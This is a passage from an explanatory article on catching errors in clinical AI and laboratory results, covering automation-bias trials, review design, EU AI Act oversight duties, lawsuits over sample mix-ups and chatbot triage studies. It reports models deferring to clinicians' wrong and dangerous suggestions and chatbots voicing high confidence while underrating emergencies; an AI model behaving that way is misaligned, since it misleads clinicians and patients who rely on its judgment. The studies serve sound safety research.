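Such overlap is likely in practice. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which researchers ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. In breast screening, tumors that are difficult for radiologists also tend to be difficult for AI. But in a study of 2,133 written cases, the models' errors were more like each other's than like the doctors'. So a doctor and a model may be a better pair than two models, though their errors still aren't independent.

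Amoei and colleagues want every hospital to fill in a table like this before it adopts a model. Clinicians would record their diagnoses first, the model would work on the same information, and evaluators would score both against a reference answer. This test is sensible because a model that fails on the cases a hospital's doctors already get wrong can be much less useful there than an equally accurate model that fails on other cases.

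The main obstacle is the number of cases. The paper suggests, for example, rejecting a model if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. Joint errors are so rare that even an independent pair would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Most clinics could never collect that many. A small clinic can still read through the cases in which both were wrong and look for a pattern, such as one rare disease or one kind of scan. The proposal is also untried, and Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a table for its own cases.

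### What doctors do with wrong advice

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment on automation bias in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy less among experienced radiologists, but the drop was still large. The most experienced rated about 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from about 80% to 20%.

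Language models explain their advice in fluent sentences, which might make errors easier to find or harder to suspect. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested this in a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations.

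Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The doctors who scored the reasoning in each answer did not know which group it came from.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
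| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The 14-point gap is an average over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the physicians given faulty advice scored about 28 points lower on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it was clearly not enough. It's also unclear whether the effect would be as large in a clinic, where far fewer than half of a good system's recommendations would be wrong. Physicians who noticed one planted error had a reason to distrust the next recommendation, and they would have less reason to look closely if they had just accepted 50 correct ones.

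Laura Zwaan, who studies diagnostic errors, and her colleagues object that a result like this shows the effect of wrong information in general, since a confident colleague or a faulty textbook might mislead a doctor just as badly. The objection is fair, because every participant in the trial received advice from the same source.

To settle the question, researchers could give doctors the same wrong advice but tell some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a senior colleague. If scores fell equally in both groups, Zwaan's explanation would be enough. If they fell further in the AI group, that would be evidence specifically of automation bias. The experiment would also need a group that received no advice. In Qazi's trial, the comparison group received unaltered advice, which probably raised its scores, so some of the 14 points may reflect the loss of good advice rather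 than harm from bad advice.

Under either explanation, the immediate problem for a clinic is that doctors accepted errors they were supposed to catch, but the explanation matters more for the remedy. If any confident source can mislead a doctor, warnings about AI would do little. Having doctors form their own view first should help in either case.

### A traffic light for doubtful advice

A general warning that AI makes mistakes applies equally to every case, so it doesn't help a doctor decide which advice to doubt. Ideally, doctors would base their trust on how likely the system is to be right about the case in front of them.

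In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether warning signals could help physicians catch AI errors. They randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to work on six cases with or without the signals. All the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. The group with signals saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as a general guide to how far to trust it. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light, based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

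The physicians with signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, but the range of uncertainty runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be anywhere from slight to large. They saw both signals together, so the result can't show whether the benchmark figure contributed anything. The study also had no group with error-free advice, so it can't show how much of the damage from the erroneous advice the signals undid.

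A larger concern is that the traffic light may show green when the checking models are wrong too. When researchers plant an error in a model's advice, other models may well get that advice right. But a natural error could come from an ambiguous case or a false entry in the record, and all the models might then make the same mistake. In Eminovic and colleagues' radiology simulation, replacing the checking model with a more capable one did not help against plausible false documents. Although a red light is a good reason to look again, a green light is much weaker evidence that the advice is right.

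### Rejecting correct advice

Some doctors make the opposite mistake and get too little from a system that is usually right. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared doctors who could use a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. Access to the model did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources.

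The doctors may have rejected good answers or asked poor questions. Goh and colleagues suggested that inexperience with prompting was part of the problem. Better software can supply the right questions, but getting doctors to accept good answers requires a different remedy.

Results like this have led some researchers to question human review altogether. According to Medical Economics, an essay in *JAMA* argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also does better than the two together. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis in which teams of clinicians and language models did not reliably beat whichever of the two was better alone.

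The arithmetic above supports part of this argument. When a system is right much more often than its reviewer, every unnecessary change is likely to make the results worse. It would be a mistake to ask a tired doctor to second-guess hundreds of sound results just to have a person involved.

But most of these trials use written cases in which someone has already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and recorded them correctly. Many silent errors begin earlier, with a mislabeled sample, a missing diagnosis code or an allergy copied from an old note. A model that reasons perfectly from false facts will still give false advice. A nurse who has seen the patient knows things the model was never given, so people are probably most useful for checking the facts in the model's input, and less useful for repeating its reasoning.

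### Whose opinion comes first

Clinics can also change the order in which the doctor and the AI give their opinions. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this with 70 American physicians between December 2024 and January 2025. They built a version of GPT-4 that gave its own assessment, compared it with the doctor's and commented on the differences. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. The rest answered first with conventional resources, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers.

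| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, AI second | 82% |
| AI first, doctor second | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, and neither differed significantly from AI alone. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment.

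The trial seems to support showing the AI's opinion first, but it is better evidence about average performance than about safety, because it did not test whether doctors could catch errors. Everett and colleagues planted none, and the AI was right most of the time, so doctors who simply deferred to it would have scored well. Doctors who deferred in the same way to a system with a serious hidden fault would pass on its errors.

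The study also shows that even advice which helps on average can do harm in individual cases. Among the doctors who answered before seeing the AI's opinion, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time. Asking the doctors for their impressions would not have revealed the 12 bad changes, because about 96% of participants said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence.

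Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians were more likely to defer to an AI suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgment. The effect was particularly strong when the suggestion came with an explanation written by a language model.

But letting the doctor go first can bias the model if it sees the doctor's answer. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases in which the model was meant to produce an independent list of diagnoses. Its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when it answered first and 48% when it answered second, even though they had told it to disregard the doctor's input.

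A model that repeats a doctor's mistake can make the doctor more confident in it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published cases to 21 versions of eight models, with and without a clinician's opinion. When the clinician's list of diagnoses left out the correct one, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and zero for Gemini 3 Pro on its highest reasoning setting.

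The models also repeated dangerous suggestions from the clinician. Of the proposed next steps that expert raters thought could lead to death, GPT-4o repeated 78%, GPT-5 on a high reasoning setting 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting 11%. Newer models may do better still, but a clinic can't assume that, and Lopez and colleagues found that even models that usually kept their own answer could change it when a clinician argued with them. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered much of the lost accuracy in the three models tested this way.

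A clinic that wants a second opinion can use a simpler method. The doctor records a brief judgment while the model works from the patient's data alone, and the software then shows both. Disagreement is informative, and agreement can't be the result of one influencing the other.

### Setting up the review

Recording a judgment first makes most sense for diagnoses and for reading images, where a clinician can reach a view without the software. It takes extra time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the doctor-first group spent an average of 57 seconds longer per case, though the difference was not statistically clear. Over 1,000 cases, that would add up to about 16 hours. Clinicians could not record a judgment before every score from a sepsis model that scores every patient every 15 minutes, but a nurse can at least examine the patient and check the latest measurements before reading the software's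 explanation.

The software should save the doctor's first judgment before it shows the model's answer. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether the doctor changed a right answer to a wrong one. Overruling the model should also be as easy as accepting its answer. If accepting takes one click and overruling takes a written explanation, busy doctors will tend to accept.

The reviewer's screen should show the original facts beside the result, because an explanation may persuade the reviewer without helping them find a mistake. In one case in Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI labeled a patient as having a fever. A doctor saw that the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F, and corrected the error. Risk scores should likewise appear with the patient's age and the other inputs behind them. The screen should also mark missing inputs and values the software filled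 in by default.

**Time for review**

The physicians in Qazi's first trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still accepted planted errors, so time alone is not enough. But too little time can make a proper check impossible. Suppose a clinic has 20 hours of staff time to review 1,000 results, 50 of which contain errors. It can spend 72 seconds on every result or five minutes on each of 240 results. Assume that a 72-second review catches 40% of errors and a five-minute review catches 80%.

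The quick look catches 20 of the 50 errors. If the clinic picks the 240 results at random, they will contain about 12 errors, and the longer review will catch about 10. To match the quick look, the 240 results would have to contain at least 25 errors, half of the total. Reviewing fewer results for longer is therefore better only if the clinic can predict fairly well which results contain errors.

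**Which cases get a second reader.** Amoei and colleagues would send a case to an independent second clinician whenever the first clinician and the model disagree. This would be substantial work, since in their example only one of the two is right in 140 of the 1,000 cases. Ideally, the second clinician also gives an opinion before seeing the other two.

Reviewing only the cases in which the doctor and the model disagree misses those in which both made the same mistake. Amoei and colleagues would also look more closely at rare, unusual or urgent cases, at output that changes when the model runs again, and at claims whose citations don't support them. A clinic should also review a small random sample of cases in which everyone agreed, to estimate how many shared errors it is missing.

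### Measuring the catch rate with planted cases

A well-designed review process can still fail, and the direct way to test it is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. The planted errors serve as positive controls for the reviewers rather than the software. Qazi's trials used this method, and a clinic can adapt it for routine use.

Staff can test reviewers with old cases in which later evidence confirmed the correct answer. They remove the identifying details, give some of the cases a wrong automated result, and mix all the cases into the normal workload as test patients. Reviewers should know that the clinic does this, but not which cases are tests. The software must block any order, letter or prescription for a test patient, and a named person should tell the reviewer about the test as soon as the reviewer signs the result.

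Errors planted to test reviewers should resemble ones the system could really make, such as a risk score calculated without a known diagnosis or a report that names the wrong side of the body. If the planted errors are too obvious, reviewers will seem to catch more errors than they really do. Planted errors should also be rare, because a reviewer who meets one in every other case will be more alert than one who meets a real error once a week. Some test cases should have correct results, so that the clinic can also measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them.

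If a team catches 40 of 50 planted errors, its true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. If it catches 16 of 20, the measured rate is still 80%, but the range widens to between 58% and 92%. A team that reviews 500 results a week could include two planted errors a week, which would take little extra time and give it about 100 within a year.

The clinic can combine this figure with the error rate from its own tests of the model to estimate how many errors get through. If the model makes 50 errors per 1,000 cases and the team catches 60% of planted errors, the team is probably missing about 20 errors per 1,000 cases. The estimate is rough because planted cases contain only the kinds of error that somebody thought of.

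A low catch rate usually has more to do with how the work is arranged than with the individual reviewers. If the clinic punishes reviewers based on their catch rates, they will have a reason to hunt for test cases or question everything, which will make the measurements less useful. It is more useful to change one thing, such as the order of the opinions or the facts on the screen, and measure again.

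### What European law requires

The American exemption for decision support depends partly on whether a professional can review the software's advice, not on how often that review finds mistakes. The European Union's AI Act has more detailed rules on human oversight for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need a certificate from a notified body.

Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the company that provides the system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires the company to enable these people to remain aware of it. It requires confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems, so a hospital does not need a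 second reader to comply.

Article 26, also published by the European Commission, sets separate duties for hospitals that use such systems. Hospitals must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the company and the authorities. They must keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months.

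None of these duties applies to AI medical devices yet. They were due to take effect in August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to August 2, 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system on the market by then will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterward. A separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities, so a public hospital should check which rule applies to its systems.

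The duties may also be reduced before they take effect. The new regulation requires the Commission to specify, by August 2, 2027, which requirements can be limited because other product laws already give equivalent protection. The Commission's separate proposal of December 2025 would make the medical device rules the main law for AI devices, according to Mondaq.

Companies and hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since July 2026 the law has stated that they do not have to guarantee any particular level of it. Qazi's first trial suggests that training alone would be a weak safeguard anyway.

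A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the Act focuses too much on the companies that provide AI and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Hospitals control much of that context, including the time allowed for review and the order in which opinions are given. The two articles also set no minimum catch rate, so a hospital could probably comply by assigning a trained, authorized reviewer who knows about automation bias but catches only 40% of the errors. Results from planted cases would give managers and inspectors better evidence of the reviewer's performance than a training certificate would.

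## Confirming a result before acting on it

If a review team catches 80% of a system's errors, only the clinician and the patient are left to notice the other 20%. They have a single result and no error rate to judge it by, but they can still decide how much to check before acting on it.

### How much checking an action needs

More checking makes sense when nobody can undo the action, when the result conflicts with other findings, and when waiting costs little. A rough way to combine these is to compare two quantities:

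harm that checking prevents = chance the result is wrong × share of wrong results the check exposes × harm of acting on a wrong result

harm that waiting causes = chance the result is right × harm of the delay

If the first is larger, it is better to check before acting. The figures below are invented, with harm on a scale from 0 to 100. In the pregnancy column, the woman is assumed to want to continue a healthy pregnancy, and in the sepsis column, a nurse is assumed to have examined the patient and to suspect sepsis too.

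| | Surgery after a genetic finding | Ending a pregnancy after a screening result | Antibiotics after a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the result is wrong | 1% | 97% | 60% |
| Wrong results the check exposes | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| Harm of acting on a wrong result | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Harm of the delay | 0.1 | 2 | 20 |
| Harm that checking prevents | 0.9 | 96 | 0.5 |
| Harm that waiting causes | 0.1 | 0.06 | 8 |

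The result should be checked before the surgery, even though 99% of such results are right. For sepsis, treatment should start before the alert is checked, although most of the alerts are wrong. A conflicting finding matters because it raises the chance that the result is wrong.

The harm ratings are as subjective as those in failure mode and effects analysis. A woman who wants more children will rate the loss of her uterus as more harmful than her surgeon might, and her rating is the one to use. In these examples, one side is at least nine times the other, so rough guesses are good enough.

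### What each check can expose

A check is useful only if it could turn out differently when the result is wrong.

| Check | Can expose | Cannot expose |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the same report | A reader's misunderstanding | A sample swap or a fault in the test |
| Compare a note with the original report | A copying error | A mistake in the original |
| Repeat the analysis on the same sample | A one-time slip in the laboratory | A sample swap, or a fault that recurs every time |
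| Use a second method on the same sample | A fault in the first method | A sample swap |
| Use the same method on a new sample | A sample swap or contamination | A fault in the method |
| Compare the sample's DNA with the patient's | Tissue from another person | A wrong reading of the right tissue |

Testing a new sample with a second method catches the widest range of errors, but it can't correct a wrong interpretation, such as a harmless variant classified as disease-causing.

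The Royal College of Pathologists' *Patient Safety Bulletin No. 9* describes a robot that picked a sample for the wrong genetic test. The laboratory had meant to test whether the person carried a cystic fibrosis variant, but it tested for Lynch syndrome instead and found a variant. A second method would probably have confirmed that variant, so the useful check was to compare the report with the order.

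A new sample is independent only if somebody collects and labels it separately. Suppose 1 tube in 1,000 is labeled with the wrong patient's name. Two separate blood draws would both be mislabeled about one time in a million. If a nurse instead fills two tubes at once and labels both from the same chart, both would be mislabeled about one time in 1,000, and the two results would agree despite the error.

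Blood transfusion services adopted a two-sample rule in response to cases of "wrong blood in tube". The bulletin raises the question of whether genetics laboratories should do the same where an error could have severe consequences, and mentions a patient who had a bone marrow transplant because of an incorrect molecular result.

### Three decisions

Someone who learns that she has a disease-causing BRCA1 variant may consider having her breasts or ovaries removed. The cancer risk builds up over years, so taking a few weeks to check the result usually adds little risk, although someone who already has cancer may have less time. She should have a clinical laboratory test a new sample, preferably by a second method, and ask when anyone last reviewed the variant's classification. A strong family history of breast or ovarian cancer makes the result more believable. If a relative with one of these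 cancers doesn't carry the variant, that is a reason to look at the result again.

A positive screening result in pregnancy should be checked with a diagnostic test before any decision to end the pregnancy. Some newer screening tests analyze fragments of DNA in the mother's blood. Most of the fragments are her own, and the rest come mainly from the placenta, not the fetus. Occasionally the placenta has an abnormality that the fetus does not, and a second blood sample would give the same false positive. Amniocentesis can reveal the error because it examines cells from the fetus, though it carries a small risk of miscarriage. The clinic should book it promptly because fewer options remain later in pregnancy.

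Sometimes the check is as simple as comparing two records. A woman surveyed for *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) described being advised to end a pregnancy because the sac had reached 25 mm with no visible embryo. She compared the doctor's note with the ultrasound report, which gave the size as 2.5 mm.

Sepsis is different because delay can kill, but staff still shouldn't treat on the alert alone. At the lower threshold in Dutta and colleagues' silent trial, automatic treatment would have given antibiotics to almost eight people without sepsis for each person who had it. A clinician should first take a few minutes to examine the patient and make sure that the readings are current and belong to that patient. If sepsis still looks likely, staff take blood cultures and start treatment without waiting for the results. They keep checking over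 the next day or two and stop the antibiotics if the evidence suggests something other than sepsis. If a patient looks seriously ill, the clinician should act on that even without an alert.

### The Kaiser Permanente lawsuit

On August 4, 2026, Cassandra Barksdale sued Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care organization, over a cancer diagnosis that belonged to someone else. The suit also names laboratory staff, according to *Georgia woman sues over wrong cancer diagnosis, unnecessary surgery* (Moyer, 2026). No court has tested the suit's claims.

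Barksdale had gone to a Kaiser medical center in Georgia with heavy bleeding and fibroids, which are noncancerous growths in the uterus. She had a biopsy on March 10, 2025, and a week later was told she had an aggressive uterine cancer, according to *Meet a 43-year-old woman who had a hysterectomy* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. She had a hysterectomy on May 15. The surgeons also removed her ovaries, fallopian tubes and four lymph nodes, CBS News reported in *Testing mix-up leads to false cancer diagnosis and unnecessary hysterectomy*.

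The suit alleges that the removed tissue contained no cancer. It says Barksdale learned in September that DNA testing had matched the cancerous sample to another patient. A revised pathology report said she should disregard the diagnosis.

Kaiser has acknowledged less than the suit alleges. In a statement printed in WSB-TV's *Woman says she had surgery for cancer, but it was a misdiagnosis*, Kaiser said that Barksdale "should not have experienced this". It also mentioned processes meant to prevent "errors like this" and steps it took "after this occurred last year". Kaiser came close to admitting a mix-up, but it did not explain how the mix-up happened, admit negligence or address the claims about Barksdale's other tests.

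One of those claims is that a CT scan around the time of the diagnosis showed no sign of cancer. The source is weak, since Attack of the Fanboy's *An Atlanta mom was told she had years to live* relays a New York Post report on the suit. Even if the claim is true, a clear scan would not have ruled out cancer, because CT can miss a small tumor in the lining of the uterus. But it would have been a reason to check further before an irreversible operation, and there were 59 days to do so.

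A second pathologist reading the same slides would probably have confirmed the cancer, because the tissue was cancerous. A new biopsy could have cast doubt on the diagnosis, and a DNA comparison could have shown whose tissue it was.

According to the suit, a laboratory worker caused the switch, not software, though the Associated Press says it is unclear how the mix-up occurred. If the allegation is right, the manual error gave no warning, just like PathLAN's failure. The Associated Press lists barcode labels among the remedies, so more automation might have helped.

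A swap can also harm the other patient. According to the suit, she had cancer without knowing it. Privacy law keeps her details confidential, so the public doesn't know whether her treatment was late.

### When the second test disagrees

A confirmatory test helps little if a conflicting result doesn't change the plan. Isis Spencer sued two Pennsylvania health systems after a 2021 hysterectomy. According to Legal Reader's *Philadelphia Jury Rules in Major Misdiagnosis Case*, another person's DNA had contaminated her biopsy slides at Main Line Health, and the laboratory reported advanced cancer. Spencer sought another opinion at Penn Medicine, where a second biopsy was negative. The surgery went ahead, and the removed tissue showed no cancer. A jury awarded $35 million and held Penn and one of its doctors responsible for $12.25 million. Penn planned to appeal, saying the doctor had relied on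 outside pathology results and didn't know about the contamination.

It is easy to see how a doctor could explain away the second biopsy. Suppose 1 cancer diagnosis in 1,000 comes from someone else's tissue, and a biopsy misses a real cancer 10% of the time. After one negative repeat, the chance of a mix-up is still only about 1%:

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1) = 0.0099

On those figures, a doctor who believes the first biopsy will be right 99 times out of 100. But the chance of a mix-up has risen tenfold, and a 1% chance of removing a healthy uterus justifies a DNA comparison. The doctor and patient should agree before the second test on what they will do if its result differs from the first.

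### What a patient can ask for

*What Else Could It Be?*, a review by Hill, Coppinger and colleagues (2024), collected questions that patients are encouraged to ask during a diagnosis. It was a first step toward a standard list, not a test of whether asking prevents errors. These questions follow from the checks above:

1. What will we do because of this result, and can we undo it?
2. What else could explain it?
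3. Does any scan, examination, earlier result or family history conflict with it?
4. Has anyone confirmed it with a new sample or a different method?
5. What would it cost me to wait for that?
6. If the second result disagrees, what will we do?

A patient facing a major decision should also request the original laboratory or imaging report, not only the summary in a doctor's note, and check that the name, date of birth, collection date and body part are correct. After a biopsy, the patient may want to ask the laboratory to keep the tissue and lend the slides for a second opinion. To check a risk score, the patient needs the age, diagnoses and other inputs used to calculate it. A genetic report should include the variant's full name and the test's limits.

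In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act supports patients' access to their electronic records, including visit notes. Many patients can read them in an online portal before their next appointment.

### What patients find in their records

Bell and colleagues surveyed patients at three American health systems in 2017. Of 22,889 who had read at least one note, 21% said they had found a mistake other than a typing error, and 42% of those called the worst one serious. The researchers could classify 356 of the mistakes that patients rated very serious. The most common type was a mistake about a diagnosis, while 23 involved the wrong patient's information and 12 named the wrong side of the body. One patient's note said she did not have a BRCA1 variant when she did.

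The 21% is the share of respondents who had ever noticed an error, not the share of notes with errors. Only about 22% of those invited answered the survey, and the researchers did not check patients' claims against the records. *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* found that 12.4% of 210 patients reported errors, and notes that some of these reports may be disagreements with a doctor. The share was higher, at 48%, among mental health patients in a four-country survey, *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records*.

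In Bell and colleagues' survey, 26% of people with a master's or doctoral degree had found a mistake in their notes, compared with 12% of those with a high school education or less. Health care workers also found more mistakes than other people did. Differences in the accuracy of the notes probably don't explain the whole gap between education groups, so a clinic that relies on patients to find errors will protect some patients less well than others.

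Many people who find errors in their health records don't report them. In a Swedish survey, *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, about 42% of people who found an error or omission did nothing. Among parents who found errors in their children's records, 56% told the clinician, according to *Adolescent and parental proxy online record access*. A visible "report a mistake" button beside each note might help. Under the proposed European Health Data Space, EU countries would let people request corrections online, according to *A Nordic Perspective on Patient Online Record Access*.

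Patients are good at checking facts about their own lives, such as an allergy, an operation or an examination that never took place, but they can't tell when a laboratory has missed a variant. The women in Sheffield knew their own ages but couldn't have known that PathLAN had used different ones.

### ChatGPT Health in January 2026

Many people now take a worrying result to a chatbot. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently to seek care. They wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 variations, for a total of 960 answers. Half the cases had a single correct answer:

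| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The 51.6% miss rate attracted the most attention, but it comes from only two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In an additional test with stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health gave the right advice all 128 times. Across both tests it missed 33 of 192 emergencies, or 17%, though that figure also depends on which emergencies the researchers chose.

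The AI tool's warnings about suicide were inconsistent. In one case, a person had thoughts of suicide and had identified a method. A crisis message appeared in all 16 runs without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) advises people with thoughts of self-harm to contact a crisis line or go to an emergency department.

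OpenAI told Pulse that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. The instructions did forbid clarifying questions and require a single letter from A to D. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of these restrictions by giving the 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the same emergencies, the models' advice was not urgent enough in 17% of answers with the original instructions. The figure was 50% when the models could answer a patient-style message in ordinary prose, and 21% when they had to answer that same message with one letter.

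All the prose answers scored as misses advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many also told the patient to go to the emergency department if, for example, a ketone test was high. Whether this advice is an error depends on whether the patient can do the test and will act on the result. A doctor reviewed a sample of 23 answers and rated 20 as safe.

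This is a good reason not to quote 52% as the failure rate of medical chatbots, but the format alone can't explain ChatGPT Health's failure in one version of the asthma case. The patient's test results pointed to approaching respiratory failure, and ChatGPT Health advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 runs. With the original instructions, the six other models recommended the emergency department for that patient in all 12 runs.

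### Later tests

OpenAI has since changed its models. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), it reported that physicians had compared answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, with answers from older models and other physicians. The new model missed warning signs less often and was less likely to fail to refer someone for care. This is evidence of progress, but it comes from the company that sells the product, and the comparison didn't repeat the ChatGPT Health test.

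*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), an independent test from August, gave 11 models descriptions of symptoms that sometimes lacked the information needed to choose a level of care. Even when told to be brief, safe and practical, the models made asking for the missing information the next step in only 33.5% of their answers to those cases. GPT-5.5 helped build the cases and classified the answers, so some of the errors may come from the scoring.

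A chatbot's stated confidence is little help in judging whether its answer is correct. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency.

Asking a different chatbot may produce a different answer. The Russian-language article *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026) describes a study in which six commercial models recommended unnecessary care in 5.4% of answers and wrongly refused necessary care in 0.6%. But in the same disputed situations, one model recommended an unneeded test less than 10% of the time and another did so 80% of the time.

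Humans also make triage errors. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of more than five million American emergency visits in which staff misjudged the urgency of 32.2%, including 3.3% that they rated too low. That 3.3% is a share of all visits, so it can't be compared with the 51.6%, which is a share of emergencies.

### Using a chatbot as a second opinion

A chatbot can explain a term in a patient's report or notice that two documents disagree, but it can't discover that the tissue came from someone else, because it works only from the documents.

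People also have trouble getting good advice out of a capable model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), three older models working alone identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The study also assigned 1,298 participants to use either one of those models or a source of their choice. Those using a model identified the condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than those using other sources. Newer models may handle these conversations better. TechTarget reported in *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* that Google's AMIE chatbot interviewed 98 patients before their primary care appointments while clinicians watched, and nobody had to stop a conversation for safety. With so few patients, the true rate of such stops could still be about 3%.

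The safest way to use a chatbot is to take it seriously when it recommends urgent care, but never to let its reassurance reduce concern. A patient with chest pain, trouble breathing or sudden confusion should seek care even if the chatbot is reassuring. A chatbot's reassurance is also no reason to skip a confirmatory test that a doctor has advised.

A chatbot is probably more useful for preparing questions than for answering them. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which Google Health offered to 5,960 American adults, found that people who used a specialized preparation tool more often felt confident about what to ask than those who used an ordinary chatbot. The study measured how prepared people felt but didn't measure whether their questions exposed any errors.

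Patients who ask a chatbot for health advice should save the conversation and show it to their doctor. Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem* describes a man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet, replaced table salt with sodium bromide and ended up in the hospital with hallucinations. His doctors could not see what the chatbot had told him.

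## Watching a system in use for errors nobody has reported

Checking a result before acting on it protects one patient. If a fault in the system caused the error, it will keep producing wrong results for other people, and each of those will look normal too. Someone who reviews hundreds of results together can often detect the fault, because it changes how many are positive, missing or corrected.

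### What to count

| Count | What a change can mean |
|---|---|
| Positive or high-risk results, as a share of tests | A fall suggests missed cases, a rise suggests false positives |
| Orders with no result after the usual time | Requests or samples are getting lost |
| Alerts, separately for each rule | A rule has stopped working or applies to the wrong patients |
| Missing inputs and default values | A link to another system has failed |
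| Overrides | A rise suggests worse advice; a fall to almost none suggests that reviewers have stopped checking |
| Corrected reports | There is a new source of error, or staff have become better at finding old ones |
| Later confirmed diagnoses, after negative results as well as positive ones | The system is missing more cases, or raising more false alarms |

A clinic should keep these counts separately for each site, machine and software version. If one of five similar sites stops reporting positives, the total falls by only about a fifth, which can look like chance variation, but that site's own count falls to zero. It also helps to record the dates of updates and equipment changes, because the date a count shifted is often the best clue to the cause.

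Orders without results need a separate list because counts of results leave them out. *Learning from screening incidents*, a collection of English cases, describes a pregnant woman who accepted a second-trimester blood test for Down's syndrome and was told to expect an appointment by post, which never came. The maternity service discovered this three months later, while compiling figures on how many women had been screened. The test is reliable for only a few weeks of pregnancy, so a quarterly figure was bound to come too late for her. A weekly list of women who had accepted the test but had no result would have shown that she had been missed.

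### How long a run of zeros can last

Suppose a clinic normally gets two high-risk results a week. If they arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none over some period is:

chance of no high-risk results = e^(−expected number)

| Weeks without a high-risk result | Number expected | Chance if everything is working |
|---|---|---|
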